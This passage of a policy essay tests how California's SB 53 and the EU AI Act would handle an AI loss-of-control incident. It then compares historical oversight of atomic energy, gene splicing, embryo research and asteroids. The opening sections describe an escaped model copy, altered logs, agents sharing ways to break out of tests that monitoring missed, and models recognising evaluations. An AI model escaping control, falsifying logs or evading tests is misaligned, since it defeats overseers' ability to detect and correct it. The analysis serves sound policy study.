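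In California, three deaths and €40 million fall far below both thresholds, so the incident is not legally a catastrophe. But loss of control that causes even one death is a critical safety incident, and the company must report it within 15 days of noticing, or tell an appropriate authority within a day if the copy still threatens lives. If the company fails to report or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 imposes no penalty for the deaths, though the families could sue under ordinary law.

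Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident serious, and signatories to the Code of Practice have ten days to report it. The maximum fine would be €120 million, which is 3 per cent of the company's turnover. But the company had not put the successor on the market, so its lawyers would cite the testing exemption. The Commission could order a recall of the older model, which had not caused the incident, but it could not recall the escaped copy of the successor.

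Changing a few details changes the answers.

| Change to the story | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hurt, but €40 million is lost | Reportable only if the altered logs count as deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Serious harm to property, though the exemption is still in dispute |
| The successor was already on sale in Europe | Same as before | Clearly covered, with recall available |
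| Twenty separate attacks kill ten people each | Every attack is reportable, but the deaths may never add up to a catastrophe | Covered if the model is on the market, since the law has no casualty threshold |
| People gradually hand over decisions to the model, with no incident | Missed | Possibly a risk to "society as a whole" |
| A government's armed forces use the model lawfully | Excluded for the US federal government | Excluded for military purposes |

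An escape that hurts nobody is the closest case to what happened in July 2026, and whether California's law covers it depends on a clause about deception that no court has interpreted. Late in the process, legislators had narrowed several categories of incident to apply only when someone suffered actual harm, even though a harmless escape is the warning officials would most want to receive.

Both reporting duties also depend on the company knowing that an incident has happened. According to OpenAI's own reconstruction, summarised by Küsters, its monitoring missed agents that were sharing ways to break out of their tests. Staff discovered this roughly two months later, because of an unrelated outage. A 15-day deadline that starts on discovery does little during those two months.

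### The objections

The numbers are arbitrary, as critics say, and nobody has explained why a catastrophe requires more than 50 victims. But every legal threshold is arbitrary at the margin, and a low one does less damage than it seems to, since any accident that could kill everyone would also pass 50. It does affect proportion, as the Lords' scale did, because neither a company's duties nor the maximum penalty grows with the number of deaths the company foresees.

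The words "foreseeable and material" probably matter more than the number. A company that puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could decide that the risk is immaterial or unforeseeable. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the company is left to settle the dispute between people who believe the warning and people who discount it, and the public can read the result.

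Newsom was right that computing power is a poor proxy for danger. If, for illustration, developers needed half as much computing each year to get the same performance, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ three years later. It would be just as capable, but California's law would no longer cover it, and Europe's only narrowly would. Training totals also leave out how many copies of a model a company runs, and hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 attack.

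Computing power is a practical proxy because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against chips and electricity. Capabilities can be tested only once a model is finished, and the model may recognise the test. The EU's threshold is better designed than California's because companies can contest it and officials can override or revise it, while only the legislature can change California's. Still, California's Department of Technology must advise on an update every year, which is more regular review than most statutes get.

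The complaint that transparency does not prevent catastrophe is harder to answer. Under SB 53 a company could, without breaking the law, publish a framework that tolerates a great deal of risk, follow it, and build a system that kills everyone. The penalties would not deter it, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. Defenders reply that the law makes voluntary promises enforceable, gives frightened employees a way to report their concerns, and collects the evidence that a stricter law would need. This is reasonable if there is time to pass the stricter law. SB 1047 would have done more, but it did not become law.

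The complaint applies less to the EU, where the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission's power is strongest over models that Europeans can already buy. According to Uuk, European think tanks and researchers, including Stuart Russell, published an open letter in November 2026 asking EU leaders to use the full range of penalties and stop relying on companies' own declarations. Lawmakers had been discussing since September whether to extend the Act to models still in testing.

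## Atomic energy, 1946 to 1977: one committee with full control

The European Union and California passed laws addressing catastrophic risks from AI before any AI system had caused a catastrophe. By contrast, when the US Congress took up atomic energy in September 1945, atomic bombs had just destroyed two Japanese cities, and members already knew the technology could kill on an enormous scale. They argued about who should control it. Congress created a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and a new congressional committee to oversee it, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

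### A fight over where to send a bill

On 6 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee of both chambers to study atomic energy. The Senate agreed three weeks later without debate. The House did not act, because President Truman's allies there wanted to keep the subject with existing committees that Democrats controlled. The fullest account of what followed is in the Congressional Research Service's 2004 report *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which considers whether Congress should use the joint committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies.

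In October 1945 Truman's War Department sent Congress a bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. The House referred it to its Military Affairs Committee, which approved it within weeks. Several senators objected to referring it to their own Military Affairs Committee because that would suggest that "atomic energy is to be used only as a war instrument". Half a century before King wrote about jurisdiction, they saw that the choice of committee would strongly influence how Congress defined the problem of atomic energy.

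The Senate got around the difficulty on 22 October by creating a special committee with power to write a bill. Vandenberg argued for a small committee, saying that a large one would scatter responsibility and that the executive would hesitate to trust it with secrets. The senators settled on eleven members. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, became chairman after defeating supporters of the War Department's bill, who wanted the post to go by seniority.

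McMahon opened wide-ranging hearings on 27 November and introduced his own bill on 20 December, while they were still under way. The bill put atomic energy under a civilian commission, whose members the president could dismiss, and created a joint committee to oversee the commission. Many of the physicists who had built the bomb were also campaigning for civilian control. By then Truman had privately dropped the War Department's bill, which would have left him little power to remove the people in charge.

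On the floor, members went back to subjects they knew. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June 1946 after talking mainly about patents and commercial uses. In the House, members worried that the commission would shut out private business or fail to keep secrets. The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August. Hardly anyone in either chamber had discussed the joint committee. So legislators who had seen photographs of Hiroshima also spent their time on patents, but this did little damage because the special committee had already written the new institutions into the bill.

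### What the committee could do

The joint committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor.

| | Ordinary committee | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Handles its own chamber's bills and may have to share them | Handled every bill mainly about atomic energy, from both chambers |
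| Information | Asks for it, or issues a subpoena | The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed"; from 1954 so did the Defense Department, on atomic matters |
| Staff | At most four professionals and six clerks under a 1946 law | No limit, and about 20 people on average |
| House and Senate versions of a bill | A separate conference settles the differences | Its own members acted as the conference, which they rarely needed |
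| Cost to a senator of joining | Uses up one of a limited number of places | None, since it was an extra seat |

From 1951 the AEC also had to submit certain plans to the committee and wait 30 days, starting with any plan to share atomic secrets with another country. The wait gave Congress time to block a decision before it took effect. A new committee could not have quite the same power, because the Supreme Court struck down this kind of congressional veto in 1983.

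Stuart Symington's career shows how much the joint committee's access mattered. He had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years and also sat on Foreign Relations, yet he learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

The committee could also enforce its right to information. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953, withheld some matters from it, saying he was also the president's confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter campaign against him, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. The committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after McCone gave assurances about how he would run the agency.

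### From secrecy to cheap electricity

The 1946 Act mentioned peaceful uses only in passing, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors today. The Act emphasised secrecy, raw materials and new weapons, and it barred private companies from using atomic energy commercially. The committee shared these priorities. It was fairly passive at first, but from late 1949 it urged the AEC to build more, and one scholar credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

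In December 1953 President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the next year Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened the way to a private nuclear industry, as the government historian Alice Buck describes. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book on agendas, that by 1955 Americans were convinced that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter".

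In Entman's terms, the committee had changed every part of the frame. It now defined the problem as reactors coming too slowly, the cause as a cautious agency, and the remedy as more money and more construction. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought its essence was its "positive sense of mission". From 1957 the committee used its control of the AEC's annual legislation to start projects that the executive opposed.

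The division between the committee and the AEC, the agency it oversaw, became less clear. According to Power Magazine, James Ramey, the committee's executive director, became an AEC commissioner in the early 1960s and a major power there. Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that the two bodies had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided what. According to *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1982), many basic decisions were made in closed meetings and then announced to the public.

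Until 1975 the AEC was also the main body protecting the public from reactors (Walker 1997). One agency therefore promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, under a committee that wanted reactors built faster. In 1957 an AEC study put the worst case for a reactor accident at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would not cover anything near that sum. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which came from the joint committee and limited the industry's total liability for one accident to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the study's figure for property damage alone. Members understood the warning but treated it as an obstacle to investment, which the act removed.

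### Critics find other ways in

Opponents had little hope of a sympathetic hearing from the joint committee, so in the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded at MIT, challenged reactor safety at the AEC's own public hearings. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* quotes Daniel Ford, a representative of the group. Ford had expected no support inside the nuclear establishment and was astonished at how many staff at the government's laboratories held views quite different from the AEC's official position. The joint committee had the best access to information in Congress but had not brought these doubts into the open. AI company staff described something similar when they told MPs in 2026 about pressure to soften their language.

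Baumgartner and Jones made nuclear power the main case in their study of how such arrangements collapse. They followed eight issues through the twentieth century, some for as long as 80 years, using magazine and newspaper indexes, a catalogue of congressional hearings, share prices, and lists of interest groups. They checked whether coverage and hearings changed in tone, and whether new committees took up a subject, before or after policy changed.

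Public opinion and congressional hearings on nuclear power changed together. Baumgartner and Jones write that within two decades of 1955 the public went from expecting almost free electricity to thinking nuclear power dangerous, risky and "somehow devious". Their finished book shows that hearings moved from the joint committee to many others and became more critical. Lichter also reported, in a 1983 article, *nuclear power decision makers speak*, that congressional and regulatory hearings had multiplied and their tone had sharpened, though he cautioned against assuming that decision-makers had become as wary as the public.

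Rival committees could hold hearings on atomic energy despite the joint committee's monopoly because the monopoly covered only bills. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995) explain in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that chambers apply strict rules to legislation but leave committees much freer to hold hearings without a bill. Ambitious chairs use such hearings to put pressure on the committee that has jurisdiction over a subject. A chairman with no right to amend the Atomic Energy Act could still call witnesses about radioactive waste in rivers.

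Some of the spread would have happened anyway, because House reforms in the early 1970s gave subcommittees more independence and hearings grew on most subjects. These changes explain the number of hearings better than their tone.

American utilities ordered 231 nuclear plants up to 1974, then 15 more, and none after 1977, according to *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001). Between 1970 and 1989 they cancelled 134 units, on which they had already spent more than $15 billion, while France cancelled two. France also had strong anti-nuclear groups, but they had no useful access to its courts or parliament.

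Delmas and Heiman explain the difference with a model in which an agency sets a policy, courts may shift it, and Congress overturns only what it finds intolerable. On an invented scale, 0 means building reactors whatever the consequences and 10 means banning them. Suppose Congress in 1960 would tolerate anything from 1 to 3. A court that preferred 6 could move policy only as far as 3, because Congress would reverse anything higher. By 1975 voters have pushed Congress towards caution and its members disagree, so it will tolerate anything from 3 to 7. The same court can now set policy at 6. Activists can win by suing, and each new suit or rule delays a plant that takes years to build on borrowed money.

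The model treats Congress as a single actor. Delmas and Heiman justify this by pointing to the joint committee's power to take bills straight to the floor. The assumption fits 1960 better than 1975, when Congress was dividing responsibility for atomic energy among several committees. They also accept that high construction costs and weak demand for electricity hurt the industry, so politics explains only part of the lack of new orders.

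### The break-up

By the early 1970s some of the joint committee's own members had doubts about nuclear safety, and others wanted to turn it into a committee on energy in general. In 1973 Dixie Lee Ray, the new head of the AEC, reorganised her staff without the committee's approval. The committee let the change stand because its members disagreed about whether to object.

Congress split the agency in 1974. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate body, which soon became part of the Department of Energy. Three days earlier, the House had told its Interior Committee to review all non-military nuclear programmes, ending the joint committee's monopoly on oversight.

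In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of its power over legislation in January 1977. Congress passed a statute abolishing it that summer, which became law on 20 September (U.S. Congress, 1977). The industry's decline was well under way by then, so the abolition was more a result of that decline than a cause.

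### Applying the four tests

A statute established the joint committee, and no committee has had a stronger legal right to information. It also survived four changes of party control, in 1947, 1949, 1953 and 1955. Democrats had been in the majority for 22 years when they abolished it, but their opinion of nuclear power had changed. Testing whether a committee can outlast a majority does not measure that kind of change.

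The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did worst on regular reporting. The 1946 Act required members to report to their chambers only "from time to time". The committee published so much unclassified material that it issued a guide to it, but according to a 1974 White House file in the Ford Library, many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters. Symington introduced a bill on the subject, and in July 1974, three years before the committee ended, its members voted unanimously for one that would require annual reports to both chambers.

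The Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes all four tests. A statute created it, it can inspect reactors and shut them down, it must report serious incidents to Congress on a schedule, and it has operated since 1975 under every combination of party control. It fits well with Peters and Hogwood's finding about agencies that already have staff and a budget.

Under the clause that abolished the joint committee, reproduced in *42 USC 2258*, legal references to it now mean whichever House and Senate committees cover the subject. Congress also copied the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the joint committee's powers into the rules of the two intelligence committees it set up in the 1970s.

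### Expertise and its price

The argument for such a committee is that it ended the executive's advantage over Congress. Its members stayed for years, had enough staff to follow technical arguments, and learned of decisions while they could still change them. Few AI hearings have given members anything close to this, and the select committee on AI that some members of Congress proposed in 2026 would probably have none of these powers.

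The same features kept others out of atomic policy. Most members of Congress knew little about atomic energy and deferred to the eighteen on the committee who did. The committee served both chambers, so the House and Senate received a single bill instead of two competing versions. It also settled many questions privately with the AEC. For about twenty-five years, people who doubted that reactors were safe had nowhere else in Congress to raise their concerns.

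The joint committee's powers alone do not explain its record. The intelligence committees have the same right to information, yet in 2004 the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". The joint committee's influence came largely from its members' agreement that they wanted more nuclear technology. A committee with equal powers and a few convinced sceptics might have heard from the laboratory staff a decade before Ford did. Making one agency responsible for both promoting nuclear technology and keeping it safe made things worse. That is a reason to look closely at the AI bills that would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose main task is to help American business.

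The 1974 split resolved that conflict for reactors but did not address nuclear weapons, the danger that had brought Congress to the subject in 1945, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no authority over them. When the joint committee closed, responsibility for the weapons went to the armed services committees, successors of the military committees that senators had tried to keep it from.

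## Gene splicing and embryo research: two biological alarms with different outcomes

After biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species, they warned that the product, called recombinant DNA, might spread disease in ways nobody could predict. In 1977, four congressional committees were competing to regulate it, but Congress never passed a law on it. Britain faced an alarm about experiments on human embryos a few years later, and in 1990 Parliament created a regulator that still licenses such experiments.

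### A warning with instructions

In 1973 researchers in California put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. Worried colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

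The eleven signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and none predicted extinction. But they gave officials much more specific information than the signatories of the 2023 statement on AI did. They described a mechanism, listed the experiments, and named the agency that should act, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause.

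### Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers mostly invited people who were doing the research or planning to. They did not seek official government representatives, and they proposed that nobody copy or distribute tapes of the meeting. Only one of the five subject areas dealt with ethics and law.

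In a show of hands, an overwhelming majority of participants agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They described four levels, ranging from lab coats and no eating at the bench to airlocks and showers on the way out. They also wanted biological containment, meaning the use of bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. A few experiments still had to wait, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

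The scientists had turned the question of whether to do the work into one of how to contain it. In Entman's terms, the problem was now escape from a laboratory, the cause was a weak barrier, and the remedy was a stronger one. This framing fitted the danger in Berg's letter well, but it left out other people's worries. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that many Americans connected gene splicing with older fears about redesigning human beings.

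The containment frame also left out people who would use the technique to make weapons. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on such work to its rules, because a 1972 treaty already prohibited biological weapons (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). This rerouted the problem to a treaty that failed to stop the Soviet Union, which had signed it and was secretly engineering germs to resist antibiotics.

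### Guidelines instead of a law

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar principles into rules. When its chairman called the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, to report success, Fredrickson told him to hold a public hearing first. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that many scientists resented this, but he thought a hearing was the only way to lower the tension and prepare for the criticism that would follow.

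NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and assigned each kind of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. One reason for combining the two kinds of barrier is that a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 would survive if someone poured it down a sink.

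Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations partly because NIH could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. But nobody could punish a company that ignored them in research it funded itself.

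### Cambridge

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the first of two packed hearings on a laboratory that Harvard planned for this research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to Time's *Doomsday*. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 containment levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported.

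The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted it to consist of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the city manager explained in a letter that he thought this would create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He appointed a panel of residents instead. The panel recommended letting the work continue under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council made those rules law in February 1977. Vellucci's attempt to ban the research failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

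The ordinance applied to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research, and created a permanent committee to check the work. Congress never passed a comparable law. The ordinance did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge now has one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world. Although the mayor's language was as lurid as any in the debate, the residents who had to answer him produced a sensible law within months.

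### Senator Kennedy's bill

Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held his first hearing on the subject two months after Asilomar. He objected that the scientists were making public policy and that "they were making it in private", according to Spivak in *Germ Line Gene Editing*. He proposed a national commission to study such advances. The Senate approved it in May 1976, but the House did not.

After NIH issued its guidelines, members of Congress introduced a dozen or more bills to control gene-splicing research. At a forum in Washington in March 1977, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned". Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that people then thought a law was inevitable and argued only about its contents.

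The most important bill was modest at first. Fredrickson's committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to everybody, and Kennedy introduced the resulting bill for the administration in April. He then rewrote it to create a federal commission that would have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and imposed fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which opposed the bill. Six of the eleven commissioners would not have been biologists. The microbiologist Harlyn Halvorson, a leading opponent, objected that the local committees would also give "too much authority to lay people", according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

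Halvorson was arguing about whether the bacteria were dangerous, and Kennedy about who was entitled to decide. But Kennedy had justified his commission by citing the danger, so any evidence that the bacteria were less dangerous weakened his case.

### Why the bills failed

Fredrickson later admitted that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew that *E. coli* K-12, the weak strain used in most laboratories, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. In June 1977, scientists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed reassuring evidence on the bacteria and the DNA carriers used in the experiments. Halvorson told legislators that four years of experiments had not made the host bacteria more harmful and had made some less harmful.

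Scientists also lobbied hard. A group of 137 signed a letter against the legislation, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 warning, regretted it and campaigned against any statute. Universities would accept a federal law if it overrode local ones like Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the override. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Environmental groups lobbied just as hard to keep local powers.

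Kennedy gave up his bill in the autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), an article hostile to the researchers, attributed this to their campaign. Fredrickson, who was on the researchers' side, also recalled that legislators lost enthusiasm for regulation after scientists appealed to them.

Meanwhile the committees got in each other's way. Two in the House and two in the Senate held hearings, and one House subcommittee's hearings filled 1,293 printed pages. Burke Zimmerman, a House aide who helped write the later bills, thought Congress had agreed on the substance all along. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum for a House health subcommittee, he wrote that nobody had ever proposed safety standards other than NIH's. Members had instead buried the bills in procedural amendments. Gene splicing had no equivalent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to settle such details.

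One scandal might have rescued the legislation. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. They discovered the mistake in March 1977, destroyed the bacteria, and repeated the work with a certified carrier, although it was technically worse and less safe. They did not mention the breach when they announced their success in May. Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned Fredrickson and the researchers about it in November. Opponents of a law could say that the breach hurt nobody and that obeying the rule had made the experiment riskier, while supporters could say that the system relied on scientists to report themselves and that these researchers had not disclosed the breach publicly for months.

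Zimmerman then tried a much smaller bill. It would have applied the safety sections of the guidelines to everyone for two years, with inspections and a $5,000 fine, while a commission studied the longer term. Fredrickson personally called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". Two House committees approved it in the spring of 1978, but it never reached the floor. By then the fear had faded, and members no longer had the same reason to spend time on the subject. Kennedy's harsher plan can't explain why this smaller bill failed.

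### What survived in America

The guidelines survived, although NIH had forgotten to include a procedure for changing them. Officials took two and a half years to issue the first revision, which came into force in January 1979. It added a procedure for changes and put more members of the public on the advisory committee. The rules then loosened quickly. In 1981 NIH exempted most work with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the code voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep it compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

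NIH did enforce its rules at least once. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission, and Fredrickson cut his funding. The advisory committee later reviewed gene therapy trials in public, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed them in private. An NIH director tried to abolish the committee in 1996 but failed. In 2019 NIH renamed the committee, gave it a broader advisory role and ended its review of individual trials.

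This kind of control depends on scientists needing the government's money. It suited a field in which NIH paid for most of the work, but it would do little to restrain AI companies that raise billions from investors.

By the early 1980s, companies wanted to release engineered organisms into the environment, starting with bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, and containment makes no sense for organisms meant to be released. In June 1986 the Reagan White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the products among agencies under existing laws. The FDA took food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture took plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and many microbes. The White House reasoned that officials should judge a product by what it is and does, not by how it was made.

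The framework applies rerouting across a whole government, and it has lasted forty years. It gives a product an experienced regulator if one of the old laws covers it. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture declined to regulate a mushroom that a scientist had edited to resist browning, because it contained no DNA from a plant pest. Few people thought the mushroom was dangerous, but the department's reason had little to do with whether it was safe to eat.

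### The Warnock inquiry

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. The technique left doctors with living human embryos in glass dishes, and many people thought it wrong to experiment on them. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise. In 2023 MPs recommended her inquiry as a model for AI.

The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984) presents her committee's findings. A minister told the Commons that July that the committee wanted scientists to experiment on embryos only under licence and only up to the 14th day after fertilisation, and wanted a new statutory body with many lay members to issue the licences (Hansard, 1984). Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed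 creating embryos for research.

BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* explains that an embryo begins to form distinct layers at roughly 14 days. An embryo can split into twins until about the same time, so some people argued that no individual exists before then. Because development is continuous, biology did not determine the exact number, and Warnock liked to point out that everybody can count to 14.

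Parliament's first reaction was hostile. In the Lords, one speaker accused the committee of proposing to create "isolated human beings for the purpose of experiment" (Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*). In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing MP, that would have banned the research. The bill lapsed after opponents used up the time available for it.

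Scientists and doctors then set up a voluntary licensing body and a campaign. Ministers consulted the public again in 1986 and put off a decision. In 1989 they introduced a bill with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one permitting it under licence, and let members vote by conscience. A few days before the Commons vote in April 1990, a London team announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid an inherited disease. MPs voted for research by 364 to 193.

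The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing in 1991. Anyone who keeps a human embryo alive in a laboratory beyond 14 days can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Why Britain got a regulator

American scientists lobbied against a law on gene splicing because they could carry on under NIH's guidelines if the 1977 bills failed. British scientists lobbied for a law on embryo research because, after the vote on Powell's bill, they had to fear a ban, and a licensing authority was the best protection they could get.

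The moral objection also lasted longer than the safety one, because experiments can show that a bacterium is harmless but not that an embryo doesn't matter. Kennedy's opponents only had to wait for better evidence, whereas Warnock's critics were still objecting six years later, and Parliament had to compromise with them. The 14-day limit made a compromise possible because members could understand it without scientific training and inspectors could check it by counting days. It also barely restricted research at the time, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for anywhere near that long.

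However, a moral frame and a clear limit were not enough to produce a law. An American government board proposed the same limit in 1979, five years before Warnock, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but officials never acted on it. Federal rules barred funding for research on fertilisation outside the body unless the board had reviewed it, and the board lost its budget in 1980. Cook-Deegan describes the result as a moratorium that no one had openly decided on. Private clinics carried on without federal supervision. Abortion divided Americans so bitterly that politicians found it easier to withhold money than to write rules. In Britain, by contrast, the government controlled Parliament's timetable and could force a vote.

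The HFEA also has regular work, unlike a body waiting for a rare catastrophe. It licenses fertility clinics as well as research, so it earns a steady income from fees, and thousands of patients have an interest in its survival.

### Revisions and gaps

Parliament has changed the law several times but left the limit alone. In 2001 it allowed embryo research aimed at treating serious diseases, in 2008 it updated the whole 1990 Act, and in 2015 it permitted a technique that uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited illnesses. An MP who took part in a review of the Act wrote in *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws* (BioNews) that the Act's foundations were sound but that the authority was struggling to keep up with technology. Cave (2023) notes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* that the authority has also survived proposals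 to abolish it or merge it with other bodies.

In 2016 scientists kept embryos alive for 13 days, and the 14-day limit began to constrain their research. In 2024 the HFEA itself recommended extending the limit, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, but only Parliament can change it. Researchers can also now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos. The Act regulates embryos and was not written with these structures in mind, so the limit may not cover them, even though it is easy to check.

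| Test of durable oversight | NIH guidelines and committee | 1986 framework | HFEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty or standing body | A standing committee, but the rules are a condition of grants | Old statutes, joined by a policy statement | Created by its own Act |
| Can obtain information | From institutions with federal money; companies volunteered it | Depends on which law covers the product | Yes, through licences and inspections |
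| Reports regularly | Open meetings and published records, with no duty to report to Congress | Each agency separately, if at all | Yes, every year, to Parliament |
| Outlasts attention and majority | The guidelines did; NIH changed the committee's role in 2019 | Yes | Yes |

### Was a weak law the right result?

The strongest defence of what happened in America is that the fears were mostly wrong. No epidemic has come out of recombinant DNA research. By 1981 Congress's technology advisers had concluded that the early worries were ill-founded, though they would not call the methods "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. Kennedy's commission would probably have taken even longer than NIH to relax its rules, and its staff and budget would have depended on the danger being real.

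The caution was still reasonable when scientists advised it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody in 1974 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He thinks the precautions delayed the research by at most two or three years.

The fears also faded partly because people tested them. In one NIH study, scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* under the tightest containment, then exposed mice to the bacteria. An opponent sued to stop the experiment and lost. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Temporary rules suit dangers that researchers can test this way, but they suit loss of control over AI less well because the system may recognise the test.

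The evidence of the late 1970s concerned accidents, mainly with the feeble K-12 strain of E. coli, so it did not address the Soviet weapons programme. It also gave Congress no reason to exempt private laboratories while the risk of accidents was still uncertain. Zimmerman's bill would have covered those laboratories for two years. If it had passed in early 1978, it would have expired in early 1980, just after NIH decided that most K-12 experiments needed much less containment.

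## Asteroids and self-replicating nanomachines: two earlier extinction warnings

The biologists of 1974 feared epidemics, not human extinction. Congress heard warnings of extinction well before anyone testified about AI, and two of them went to the House Science Committee. Members responded to the warning about asteroids by giving NASA a target and a deadline. They also heard a warning about microscopic machines that copy themselves, and passed a law to fund the technology that might produce them.

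### Counting asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Nine years later an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. According to NASA, the House committee then asked for two studies, one on finding such objects faster and one on diverting or destroying any that threatened life on Earth.

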